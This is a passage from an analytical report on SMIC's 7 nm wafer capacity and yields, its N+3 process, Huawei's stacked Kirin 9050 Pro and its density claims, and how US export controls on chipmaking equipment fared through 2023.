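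Cost influenced what SMIC made, even with state backing. In 2025 it used a relatively small share of its advanced capacity for Ascend AI dies because phone processors made better business sense, according to Patel and colleagues. To the extent that the controls caused the low yield, this is a more meaningful success for them than an expensive phone chip would be, because Washington most wanted to keep AI chips from China. It is also less durable, because Beijing could order SMIC to make AI chips at a loss and because every reduction in defect density (D0) helps large chips most.

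A fab with no spare capacity can't make up for a low yield by spending more. At a 10 per cent yield, making processors for 60 million phones a year would take about 83,000 wafers a month, more than twice the output in CSIS's calculation. At 50 per cent it would take about 17,000, and at 86 per cent fewer than 10,000.

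## How many chips SMIC could make

In September 2023, Raimondo said there was no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale", which is a claim about quantity. Officials who defended it often talked about quality instead. Estevez, for example, told lawmakers that SMIC's process was "low-yield", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*. But a fab with enough machines can make up for a low yield by processing more wafers, so Raimondo's claim depends on how many wafers SMIC could process each month and how many of them it devoted to 7 nm.

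### The estimates of 2023

SMIC had given capacity figures for SN1, its 14 nm fab in Shanghai, but no public data existed on SN2, where it made 7 nm chips. SN1 was producing 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 and had a capacity of 15,000 by the end of 2020, according to CSIS. SMIC planned to reach 35,000 there by the end of 2022. Guolian Securities, a Chinese investment adviser, reported in June 2020 that SMIC also had a target of 35,000 wafers a month for 7 nm production at SN2, but gave no date.

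In the autumn of 2023 an industry source told Allen that the two fabs together could process 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and finer, and that about a third of this capacity was going to 7 nm. This seems to conflict with Allen's view that SN1 alone had probably reached its target of 35,000, which would leave nothing for SN2. The source's figure seems more reliable, because Allen was only assuming that SMIC had met its plan. A third of that figure is slightly under 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nm.

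If half the chips worked, 12,000 wafers a month would give Huawei about 42 million phone processors a year. TSMC had made more than 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, so SMIC was small by comparison. But Huawei expected to sell only about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023. Raimondo may have been right about the evidence her department had three weeks after the launch, but "not at scale" was probably already wrong as a description of SMIC's production for phones.

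CSIS also published a hypothetical maximum. If SMIC used all 35,000 wafers for 7 nm and every chip worked, it could make enough chips for 231 million phones a year, more than five times what the source's figures imply for 2023.

Allen's sources expected SMIC's advanced production capacity to grow rapidly. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have legally bought enough advanced DUV machines to support more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and finer. He projected from a SMIC notice that SN2 would have all its equipment by July 2024. Industry sources told Allen that this was reasonable, and that SN1 and SN2 would probably reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. SMIC still had customers for 14 nm chips, so only part of that capacity would go to 7 nm.

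### Counting the scanners

Patel and colleagues instead estimated 7 nm capacity from the number of lithography machines, or scanners. They had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion DUV scanners by the middle of 2024. ASML claims that its latest model in the relevant series, the NXT:1980Fi, can expose 330 wafers an hour, one layer at a time. Patel and colleagues halved this to 165, since SMIC probably had an older version and might need twice as much light per exposure as ASML assumes. They then assumed that each wafer had to pass through a scanner 60 times.

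The calculation is:

wafers per month = scanners × passes per hour × working hours per month / passes per wafer

A month has about 730 hours, so 15 scanners each making 165 passes an hour could complete 1.8 million passes. At 60 passes per wafer, that is about 30,000 wafers a month, the figure Patel and colleagues published. It assumes that the scanners never stop. The table shows how the figure changes if they sometimes stop, or if a wafer needs a different number of passes.

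| Passes per wafer | Scanners always running | Running 85% of the time | Running 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45,200 | 38,400 | 31,600 |
| 50 | 36,100 | 30,700 | 25,300 |
| 60 | 30,100 | 25,600 | 21,100 |
| 80 | 22,600 | 19,200 | 15,800 |

Scanners stop for maintenance, repairs and gaps between batches, but Patel and colleagues more than allowed for this by halving the speed. With scanners running 85 per cent of the time, SMIC would need 193 passes an hour to reach 30,000 wafers, still far below ASML's 330.

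The number of passes is harder to estimate. Only about 40 of the 60 layers are critical, and older scanners can print some of the others, so the newest scanners may make fewer than 60 passes. But they may also make more, because Patel and colleagues count layers, and some critical layers need two or more exposures. If 20 of them needed a second exposure, the total would be 80 passes. The same 15 scanners could therefore support between about 16,000 and 45,000 wafers a month.

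Patel and colleagues had also heard a rumour that the fab would reach 50,000. They first thought this too high, but decided it was possible if SMIC cut the number of passes per wafer to 50 and used less light, closer to the amount ASML assumes. SMIC would then need 228 passes an hour from scanners that never stopped, or about 270 from scanners running 85 per cent of the time, which is possible on paper but leaves little margin.

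The weakest part of the calculation is the count of 15 scanners, which came from claims that Patel and colleagues said they could not validate. They also counted only scanners, and a fab can't produce more than its scarcest tool allows. SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, for example, had been short of ion implanters. But Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners in total, so it could have moved some from older lines if it gave priority to 7 nm wafers.

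### How the forecasts turned out

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

| Date | Wafers per month | What the figure covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | about 12,000 | 7 nm | Industry source of CSIS |
| End of 2024 (forecast in 2023) | 50,000 | 14 nm and finer, SN1 and SN2 | Industry sources of CSIS |
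| About 2025 (forecast in 2023) | 30,000 | First 7 nm fab only | Patel and colleagues |
| End of 2025 (forecast that September) | 45,000 | 7 nm and finer, all of SMIC | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 (forecast in 2025) | 60,000 | 7 nm and finer, all of SMIC | Patel and colleagues |

If the 2025 figures are roughly right, SemiAnalysis's 2023 prediction that SMIC would reach at least 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by about 2025 has held up best. Allen's sources had predicted 50,000 by the end of 2024, but their figure included 14 nm chips, so the later estimates can't confirm it. The administration's suggestion that SMIC could not produce in quantity looks wrong. But SemiAnalysis also made the later estimate that seems to confirm its forecast, so an independent check would be very useful.

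### What Huawei's phones suggest

Huawei reportedly planned to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors. At a yield of 50 per cent, SMIC would have needed to make about 17,000 wafers a month to supply them. If the yield had risen to about 71 per cent, the 12,000 a month it was already making would have been enough, so the plan didn't require a great expansion of production.

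The 60 million figure was a plan, however, and a sales total for Huawei would not show how many phones had a SMIC-made processor. SMIC's accounts give a rough upper limit. In the third quarter of 2025, smartphone chips brought in 21.5 per cent of its wafer revenue, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SMIC's results. That was about $490 million, enough to pay for about 16,000 wafers a month at $10,000 each, the price CSIS assumed. If 70 per cent of the chips worked, as Epoch AI supposed for the Kirin 9020, those wafers would supply about 63 million phones a year. If Huawei was paying the 40 per cent premium that the Financial Times reported, the estimate falls to about 45 million.

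SMIC also makes many other phone chips, such as those that manage power, so Huawei's processors can account for only part of this revenue. Unless Huawei was getting its wafers cheaply, it was probably buying fewer than 60 million SMIC-made phone processors a year in 2025, and it is unlikely to have bought more in 2024, so the forecast looks optimistic. But even half that number would be mass production, and Huawei has kept its phones supplied through three more processors since the Kirin 9000s, the 9010, 9020 and 9030.

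### What SMIC's results can show

SMIC's overall results for 2026 suggest that it has more orders than it can fill. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.19 billion, 34 per cent more than a year earlier, and it used 97.3 per cent of its capacity. In the third quarter of 2023, when the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, it used only 77.1 per cent, according to DIGITIMES figures.

These totals are a poor guide to 7 nm production, because most of SMIC's business is in older chips. The company reports capacity in 8-inch equivalents, a unit based on the smaller wafers used in older fabs. One 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 units, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). SMIC's total capacity of 1.117 million units a month is therefore about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm, and even 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be 12 per cent of that. In 2023 the 7 nm lines could have been full even though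 a quarter of the company's total capacity was idle.

The AI boom is also limited evidence about SMIC's 7 nm lines. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the record quarter to AI-related chips such as power-management parts, specialty memory and controllers. These chips support an AI processor but don't do its calculations. An analyst quoted in *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (Global Times, 2026) said that they mostly use processes of 28 nm and above. SMIC itself avoids discussing advanced chips. Its interim report lists seven current research projects, the most advanced of which are at 28 nm.

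An output of 60,000 advanced wafers a month seems hard to reconcile with SMIC's revenue. At $10,000 each, that many would have earned SMIC $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 per cent of its wafer revenue. Its other wafers would then have sold for an average of about $480 per 8-inch equivalent, less than half the company's overall average of $1,008. That seems too low for a company that was raising its prices. With 30,000 advanced wafers a month, the average for the others would have been a more believable $760.

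So SMIC may have been making far fewer than 60,000 advanced wafers a month. But Huawei may also have been paying less than $10,000 a wafer, and at about $6,000 the accounts would fit 60,000 wafers just as well. Patel and colleagues also estimated capacity rather than output, and a new line can take several quarters to reach full output after its machines are installed. The accounts give no reason to doubt that SMIC reached 30,000 wafers a month, but they leave some doubt about whether output has doubled since.

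### Why AI chips made the same capacity look small

In 2023 people mostly asked whether SMIC could supply the chips for Huawei's phones. By 2026 Chinese technology companies also wanted SMIC to make replacements for the AI chips that the United States would not let them buy. In July 2026, 15 Chinese AI chip designers were competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, according to Liang and Li (2026) in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. They described this capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design the chips.

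The shortage could have arisen without any fall in SMIC's output, because an AI chip uses far more silicon than a phone processor. A wafer has room for about 600 processors the size of the Kirin 9000s but only about 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C, and each 910C needs two. If 70 per cent of the phone processors and 40 per cent of the AI dies worked, a thousand wafers would provide about 420,000 phone processors or 16,000 Ascend 910Cs. A fab that can supply a major phone company can therefore be much too small to supply a national AI industry.

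Patel and colleagues underestimated this difference in 2023, as did Allen. Patel and colleagues wrote that 30,000 wafers a month could produce more than 10 million dies a year like the one in Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, "even with 50% yields". Their arithmetic is right, but 50 per cent would have been an excellent yield for a die that large. At the defect density they reported for SMIC, about a third of the dies would work, or 7.7 million a year. Only about 140,000 would work if the defect density were the one implied by a 50 per cent yield on phone chips. Allen similarly suggested that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year even at low yields.

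Actual production was much lower. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025. Many of these contained dies from TSMC. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the simpler, single-die 910B. Making them at a yield of 40 per cent would take about 6,500 wafers a month, roughly a seventh of the capacity they expected SMIC to have by the end of the year. SMIC could have made more, but it was using most of its advanced wafers for other products.

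SMIC has some freedom to use more of its wafers for AI chips, because it doesn't have to supply processors for all of China's phones. Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy processors made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues also believed that Huawei was getting server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for AI.

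### When memory runs out first

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, so a shortage of HBM can limit chip output even if SMIC makes more wafers. The Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of HBM before it ran short of 7 nm dies.

China had bought about 13 million memory stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung alone sent 7 million in the month between the announcement of American restrictions in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Once this stockpile was gone, Huawei would have to rely on CXMT, which Patel and colleagues expected to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei could make more than 5 million chips, which would take about 26,000 of SMIC's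 wafers a month at a 40 per cent yield.

If a shortage of memory held back production of Ascend chips, their low output is poor evidence that the October 2022 fab controls limited SMIC. The later restrictions on memory would explain much of the shortfall. The memory shortage would also make SMIC's capacity look more adequate than it was, because Huawei would have no use for more processor dies than it had memory for.

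The competition for wafers in 2026 suggests that Patel and colleagues were too optimistic when they predicted that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend. They were thinking mainly of Huawei, though, and a fab can have enough capacity for its favoured customer while 14 others wait. Some designers can also avoid the memory shortage by using slower, more ordinary memory, which is a poor choice for the largest language models, but their chips still need a 7 nm die. Both shortages may be real, and a company's design and standing with SMIC probably determine which one it meets first.

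### Beyond SMIC's own factories

SMIC was still the only foundry in mainland China able to make 7 nm chips when it reported its results for the third quarter of 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top foundry SMIC posts record revenue despite US sanction warning*. Tom's Hardware described it the same way in August 2026 (Luke James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). This may be about to change. In June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner reported that SMIC was licensing N+2 and its successor, N+3, to Huali Microelectronics (HLMC), part of the Hua Hong group, at the government's direction and not by choice. In September Hua Hong Grace, another company in the group, completed its purchase of 97.5 per cent of HLMC (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*).

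A licence could save HLMC years of development, because SMIC has already worked out the order of the steps and the settings for each machine. HLMC would still need its own scanners, etching tools and deposition tools, and would have to learn to run the process at a reasonable yield. There is no published estimate of how many 7 nm wafers HLMC makes, if any.

Huawei is also adding its own capacity. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, having bought almost none in 2022, and Patel and colleagues cited reports that the fabs they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. That timetable was ambitious, because in September 2025 SMIC was still making all of the high-volume chips that Huawei got from Chinese factories.

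Ahmad and Wagner argue that sanctions aimed at SMIC alone become less effective once its knowledge has spread to other companies. That is true of the Entity List, which covers only named companies, but the end-use control would cover an HLMC building as soon as it started using N+2. That use would be hard to detect. Suppliers have known for years that SN2 makes advanced chips, but Hua Hong's main business is at 28 nm and above, so an order from one of its factories for a machine that works at both 28 nm and N+2 would look ordinary.

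## Whether SMIC could go beyond 7 nanometres

If HLMC and Huawei's own fabs learn to run N+2, China will have more of the 7 nm chips it has been making since 2023. Better chips need a finer process, and people disagreed from the start about whether SMIC could develop one without EUV. Forecasts in 2023 ranged from a "hard stop" at 7 nm (Schleich and Reinsch) to a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 (Patel and colleagues).

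Burn Lin, who invented the immersion lithography that SMIC relies on, estimated that immersion machines with multiple exposures could reach 5 nm at most, and that an acceptable yield would be very hard to achieve. Liang reported his estimate in *Huawei's Kirin 9000S chip made by SMIC is only a breakout* in September 2023.

Because "5 nm" is only a label, we need a measure such as transistor density to judge these forecasts. TSMC's first 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, and its 5 nm process fits about 138 million. A true 5 nm process from SMIC should come close to 138 million.

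### Two more years of N+2

Huawei's next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and the Kirin 9020, stayed on N+2. TechInsights had expected the flagship phone of late 2024 to carry a 5 nm chip called the Kirin 9100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. The phone carried the Kirin 9020 instead. This chip measured 137 mm², 28 per cent more than the Kirin 9000s, so Huawei was improving its processors partly by making them larger. Larger chips meant that Huawei, which was short of wafers, got fewer processors from each one.

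Similar rumours followed about a laptop that Huawei launched in May 2025. A month later, TechInsights reported in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) that the laptop's processor was another N+2 chip. TechInsights inferred that SMIC probably could not yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale, and that US controls were probably still slowing SMIC down. At the time, TechInsights used "5nm" and "N+3" interchangeably.

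SMIC's N+3 process appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones that Huawei launched in November 2025. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights described N+3 as a further shrink of SMIC's 7 nm technology. It wasn't a 5 nm process, and TechInsights called it "significantly less scaled" than those of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*.

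### What N+3 measures

TechInsights gave its figures only to subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner published their own in June 2026. They cut up a Kirin 9030 Pro and, for comparison, a cheap phone processor that TSMC made on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 (high-density cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
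| Pitch of the lowest metal layer, M0 | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of M1 | 38 nm | 57 nm (derived) |
| Pitch of M2 | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of M3 | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
| Fin height relative to width | about 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

N+3 is about 5 per cent denser than N6 and 22 per cent denser than N+2, but 18 per cent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process. TechInsights agrees with Ahmad and Wagner on where N+3 ranks, although headlines about their work gave opposite impressions of how well SMIC was doing.

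The whole gain over N+2 comes from smaller cells, as both the gate pitch and the cell height shrank by 9.5 per cent. Tom's Hardware had wrongly taken TechInsights' wording to mean that the gate pitch had barely changed. Huawei's middle-sized cores provide a check, because their design is almost the same in the Kirin 9020 and the 9030. Each core shrank by about 22 per cent. Smaller cells alone would have shrunk each core by 18 per cent, and tidier layout probably explains the rest.

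SMIC saved some of the height by putting the contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas in N6 it is off to one side. SMIC also made its fins taller, narrower and squarer than TSMC's, which gives the gate better control of the current but makes the fins harder to manufacture. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC used quadruple patterning, starting from ridges at a pitch of 128 nm to get fins 32 nm apart. The memory cells also shrank by about 19 per cent, partly because N+2's had been unusually large. These changes took skill, and they make N+3 more than a renamed N+2.

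### A tighter pitch than Intel's

The finest wires on N+3 are about 10 per cent closer together than those on Panther Lake, a processor that Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. Panther Lake's tightest pitch is 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner used this comparison in their headline, then called it cherry-picked. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* misreported it as showing that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 10 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than Panther Lake. N+3 has 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than Intel's densest 18A cells, and about 31 per cent fewer than the faster cells that Panther Lake mostly uses.

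These wires are in M0, the lowest metal layer, which only connects transistors within a single cell. SMIC fits five of them between the power lines of each N+3 cell, compared with four in N+2 and N6, and the N+3 cell is also shorter, so the wires had to be closer together. Intel had less need to put its wires close together because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which leaves the whole front for signals. 18A allows a wire pitch as small as 32 nm, but Panther Lake doesn't use one that small.

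A pitch of 32.5 nm is also too fine for double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for M0. The cross-sections show some of its drawbacks. The wires alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Narrow, uneven wires tend to have higher resistance. The tight pitch is better evidence of how hard SMIC had to work without EUV than of how good the finished process is.

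### Slower, and much less efficient

The Kirin 9030 Pro is slower than newer phone chips and, according to Ahmad and Wagner, uses far more energy for the same work. Its largest processor core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's small low-power core is 20 per cent faster at integer work and draws 1 watt, so it does more than five times as much work for the same energy. Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's core at about the same power.

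The latest designs are further ahead. The large core in Apple's M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's, and Arm's C1 Ultra is twice as fast. Huawei improved most in graphics, by 70 to 79 per cent over the Kirin 9020 in two standard tests, but the newest chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek are still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

SMIC is responsible for only part of this gap. The M5 core does 60 per cent more work in each clock cycle, largely because of its design, and its clock must be about 1.7 times as fast to account for the rest. Clock speed depends more on manufacturing, but the effects of design and manufacturing are hard to separate, since a denser process gives designers more transistors for a wider core. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. On N6, designers can also use cells with three fins, which are larger and faster, for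 the circuits that limit a chip's speed.

Two of Huawei's three types of core also failed to hold their rated maximum speed. One of them, the middle core, was 7 per cent less efficient at integer work than its predecessor, despite the finer process. The smallest core improved by 45 per cent on the same measure, so N+3 can save power, but Huawei seems to have used much of the benefit to increase speed.

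### Finer lines and power from the back

SMIC has not published a plan for its next process. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what an N+4 might look like if SMIC kept to DUV, and it would take several changes at once:

1. SMIC goes back from five M0 wires per cell to four, and halves the gap that isolates the two types of transistor in the cell. Cell height falls from 228 to 198 nm.
2. The shorter cell forces the pitch of M2 down from 40 to about 35 nm, so that layer needs quadruple patterning as well.
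3. The gate pitch falls from 57 to 54 nm, which Intel managed on its 10 nm process without EUV.
4. M1 either shrinks to 36 nm, which probably means quadruple patterning on a further layer, or relaxes to 54 nm and leaves designers less freedom to route signals.

The result would be 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm process. Each change is plausible by itself, but SMIC would have to make them all work on the same wafer, and each extra round of patterning adds masks and alignment errors. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the DUV machines that ASML may sell to China align a layer to within 1.6 nm, whereas its newest one, which China can't buy, gets below 1 nm. That difference matters on a wire about 20 nm wide. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, and to leave less room for error.

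For a possible N+5, they suggest moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. The factory would have to thin the wafer, turn it over, align a new pattern with the transistors on the other side and expose contacts to them. Cells could then shrink to 170 nm high, for a density of 163.6 million, which would pass TSMC's 5 nm density. This would not contradict Lin, whose limit concerned what DUV machines can print, because the finest wires could relax to about 34 nm. It would still be much more expensive than using EUV.

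### Stacking one chip on another

Huawei's own plan relies less on finer lines. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He Tingbo (2026), who runs its semiconductor business, proposed making chips faster by shortening the distance signals travel. Her main technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers of silicon joined face to face. A signal that would have crossed hundreds of micrometres of wire can instead travel a few micrometres to the other layer, which takes less time and energy.

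The joining method is called hybrid bonding. The factory polishes two finished wafers, aligns them, presses them together and heats them, so that the insulating surfaces bond and the copper pads on each side expand and fuse. Some of the most advanced commercial logic chips have pads about 10 micrometres apart. Huawei reduced this spacing to 1.5 micrometres, with about 50 million connections on one chip, according to He's second paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). Only 10 to 15 per cent of those connections carry signals.

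Export controls restrict this route less. He Tingbo writes that Huawei reached the 1.5-micrometre pitch with 40 nm tools, which are far older than the tools the 16/14 nm threshold was meant to block. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan told TechSoda that China can more easily obtain machines that bond whole wafers, a speciality of the Austrian company EVG, than machines that place single chips on a wafer. Naura and another Chinese toolmaker, Piotech, also supply bonding equipment.

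The first LogicFolding processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026 in a folding phone, and from October in the most expensive versions of the Mate 90. Reviewers at Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open and identified an N+3 die bonded to an N+2 die, as Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes, but an independent reading of the die photographs reached the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). So three years after the Mate 60 Pro, Huawei's best phone chip used no process newer than N+3, and half its silicon was made with the process used for the Kirin 9000s.

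The split between the chip's dies is also simpler than the name LogicFolding implies. In the main core, most of the computing circuits are on the upper die, with the fast memory directly beneath them. AMD already stacks memory on processors in a similar way, though Huawei's connections are much denser.

According to Huawei's He Tingbo, the chip's main core used 41 per cent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same performance, its graphics unit 58 per cent less and its AI unit 66 per cent less. The AI figure overstates the benefit of stacking, because Huawei also replaced one large and two small AI cores with four large ones, which could run slower at a lower voltage. At full speed, the main core, graphics unit and AI unit all produce more heat per unit of area than before. Bernstein, an investment research firm cited by IT之家, thinks the chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about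 four years to about three.

### The density claim

Huawei says the new chip holds 238 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Yet Ahmad and Wagner found only 113.4 million in the older chip. The difference comes from the formula, which He Tingbo gives as:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

With N+3's dimensions of 57 and 228 nm, this gives 154 million. The calculation assumes two transistors for every gate pitch along a cell, with no space lost. Ahmad and Wagner use a weighted average of two common circuits, which allows for the lost space. Huawei's formula gives a result 35.7 per cent higher than the usual count, as the consultant Wu Zihao pointed out in Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), so the 238 million becomes about 175 million.

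The figure of 175 million counts transistors in both layers per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Per square millimetre of silicon, the figure is about 88 million, lower than for N+3 alone. The Kirin 9050 Pro uses two dies of 121 mm² each, about 70 per cent more silicon in total than the Kirin 9030. Stacking saves space inside a phone and shortens the wires, but it does not relieve SMIC's shortage of wafers. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said before the Mate 90 launch that capacity for phone chips "remains tight" and that the company's AI chips draw on the same supply, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). The standard Mate 90 still uses the Kirin 9030.

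Bonding whole wafers also lowers yield, because the factory can't discard bad dies first. If 80 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, only 64 per cent of the pairs will. Caixin reports that He Tingbo said the yield was still slightly better than the previous chip's. That is possible, since each die is smaller than the Kirin 9030 and half the dies come from a mature process, but Huawei has published no yield figure.

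He Tingbo's first paper also gives the top clock speed of each generation. The later entries in this table are targets.

| Year | Processor | Top clock speed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kirin 9000s | 2.6 GHz | Sold |
| 2024 | Kirin 9020 | 2.65 GHz | Sold |
| 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | 2.75 GHz | Sold |
| 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | 3.1 GHz | Sold |
| 2027 | Not yet named | 3.39 GHz | Working test chips |
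| 2028 | Not yet named | 3.71 GHz | Target |
| 2029 | Not yet named | 4.0 GHz | Target |

Huawei's better designs and SMIC's finer process together raised the clock speed by less than 6 per cent in two years. Stacking then raised it by nearly 13 per cent in one year. But Apple's and Qualcomm's chips already ran above 4 GHz in 2025, according to heise online, so even if Huawei meets its 2029 target, it will reach a speed that its competitors passed at least four years earlier.

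Huawei's boldest target is a density "equivalent" to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner convert this to 295 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, and think it would take a third layer of silicon, some use of EUV or a much finer DUV process. AMD's stacked MI450X, an AI chip due in 2026, has 460 million when counted Huawei's way. Huawei's announcement gave 2031 as the date, but its paper projects a rise "toward 400" million between 2026 and 2035. That figure uses Huawei's own formula and equals 295 million on the usual count, so Huawei could reach the target four years late without contradicting the paper. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its AI chips until the Ascend 990, around 2030.

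### A ceiling or a slower climb

TSMC took roughly two years, from 2018 to 2020, to go from 7 nm to 5 nm, which raised transistor density by about half. SMIC took 27 months to go from the chip in the Mate 60 Pro to the one in the Mate 80, which raised density by 22 per cent. It then went at least another year without putting a finer process on sale. By December 2026 it still hadn't matched TSMC's 2020 process, so its lag had grown from about five years at the launch of the Mate 60 Pro to at least six.

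The forecast of a true 5 nm chip by the end of 2026 looks wrong with only a few weeks left, and SemiAnalysis's own teardown is the best evidence against it. Schleich and Reinsch were more accurate, since analysts still class N+3 as 7 nm, but "hard stop" was too strong because the process later gained 22 per cent in density. Nobody has tested Lin's limit yet. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all used EUV for their 5 nm generations, so there is no precedent for mass-producing 5 nm chips without it.

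Huawei's He Tingbo now writes that shrinking past 7 nm requires EUV, "which cannot be accessed". She was promoting an alternative to shrinking, so she had a reason to exaggerate, and SMIC seems to have a difficult route to about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. The evidence therefore fits slower, more expensive progress better than a fixed limit, though single-layer chips may well reach a limit near 5 nm.

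Most of the delay seems to come from SMIC's lack of EUV, which predates the October 2022 rule. Intel could buy any tool it wanted but still ran years late when it relied on quadruple patterning at 10 nm. Even with free access to American equipment, SMIC might also have needed more than two years to get from N+2 to N+3 without EUV.

N+3 is a fairer test of the October 2022 rule than the Kirin 9000s was, because it reached the market three years after the rule and more than two years after the Japanese and Dutch controls. It also needs more deposition and etching than N+2, and SMIC had depended on American machines for those steps. Tom's Hardware states that SMIC made it with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, but gives no source. Wherever the tools came from, the rule did not push SMIC back towards 14 nm, as Allen thought it was meant to, or hold it at N+2. The rule may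 have delayed SMIC or reduced its wafer output, but nobody has been able to measure that separately from the effect of doing without EUV.

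## How governments responded and what changed

The United States and its allies had tightened the fab controls several times by the time SMIC's N+3 process reached the market in November 2025. The Mate 60 Pro was only part of the reason, since BIS was already revising its rule before the phone appeared. The US government never announced the measure aimed most directly at the factory that made the chip.

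### The inquiry into SMIC and Huawei

The Commerce Department confirmed on 7 September 2023 that it was seeking more information about the chip. TechInsights had already learned most of what could be learned by examining it. It was harder to determine whether SMIC had broken the 2020 foreign direct product rule by making the chip for Huawei.

That rule requires a licence for a chip made with American equipment if the seller knows that Huawei or one of its listed affiliates is a party to the sale. SMIC's fabs depended on American machines, and HiSilicon designed the chip, so SMIC knew who the customer was. There is no sign that BIS granted a licence, and it is hard to see how SMIC could have complied without one. In March 2024 Estevez told McCaul that SMIC had "potentially" broken the law, which was about as far as an official could go without bringing a case.

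An enforcement case against SMIC would have achieved little. American officials can visit a Chinese fab only with Beijing's consent, and Beijing does not accept that US law governs a sale between two Chinese companies. SMIC could ignore a fine, and it was already on the Entity List. The remaining penalties, such as blocking sanctions, would also have affected its older fabs, which American toolmakers supply legally. No penalty against SMIC over the Kirin 9000s is publicly known. The Commerce Department put pressure on SMIC's suppliers instead.

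### The October 2023 equipment rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) released a new rule on chipmaking equipment on 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone went on sale. The phone may have influenced some details, but an update was due anyway. A rule of this length takes months to write, and BIS used it to answer 43 public comments on the October 2022 equipment controls, for which the comment period had closed in January. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS under Biden updated its chip controls every year "like clockwork". BIS also wrote that the October 2022 rule had "accomplished U.S. national security objectives", which was a bold claim to make so soon after the phone's launch.

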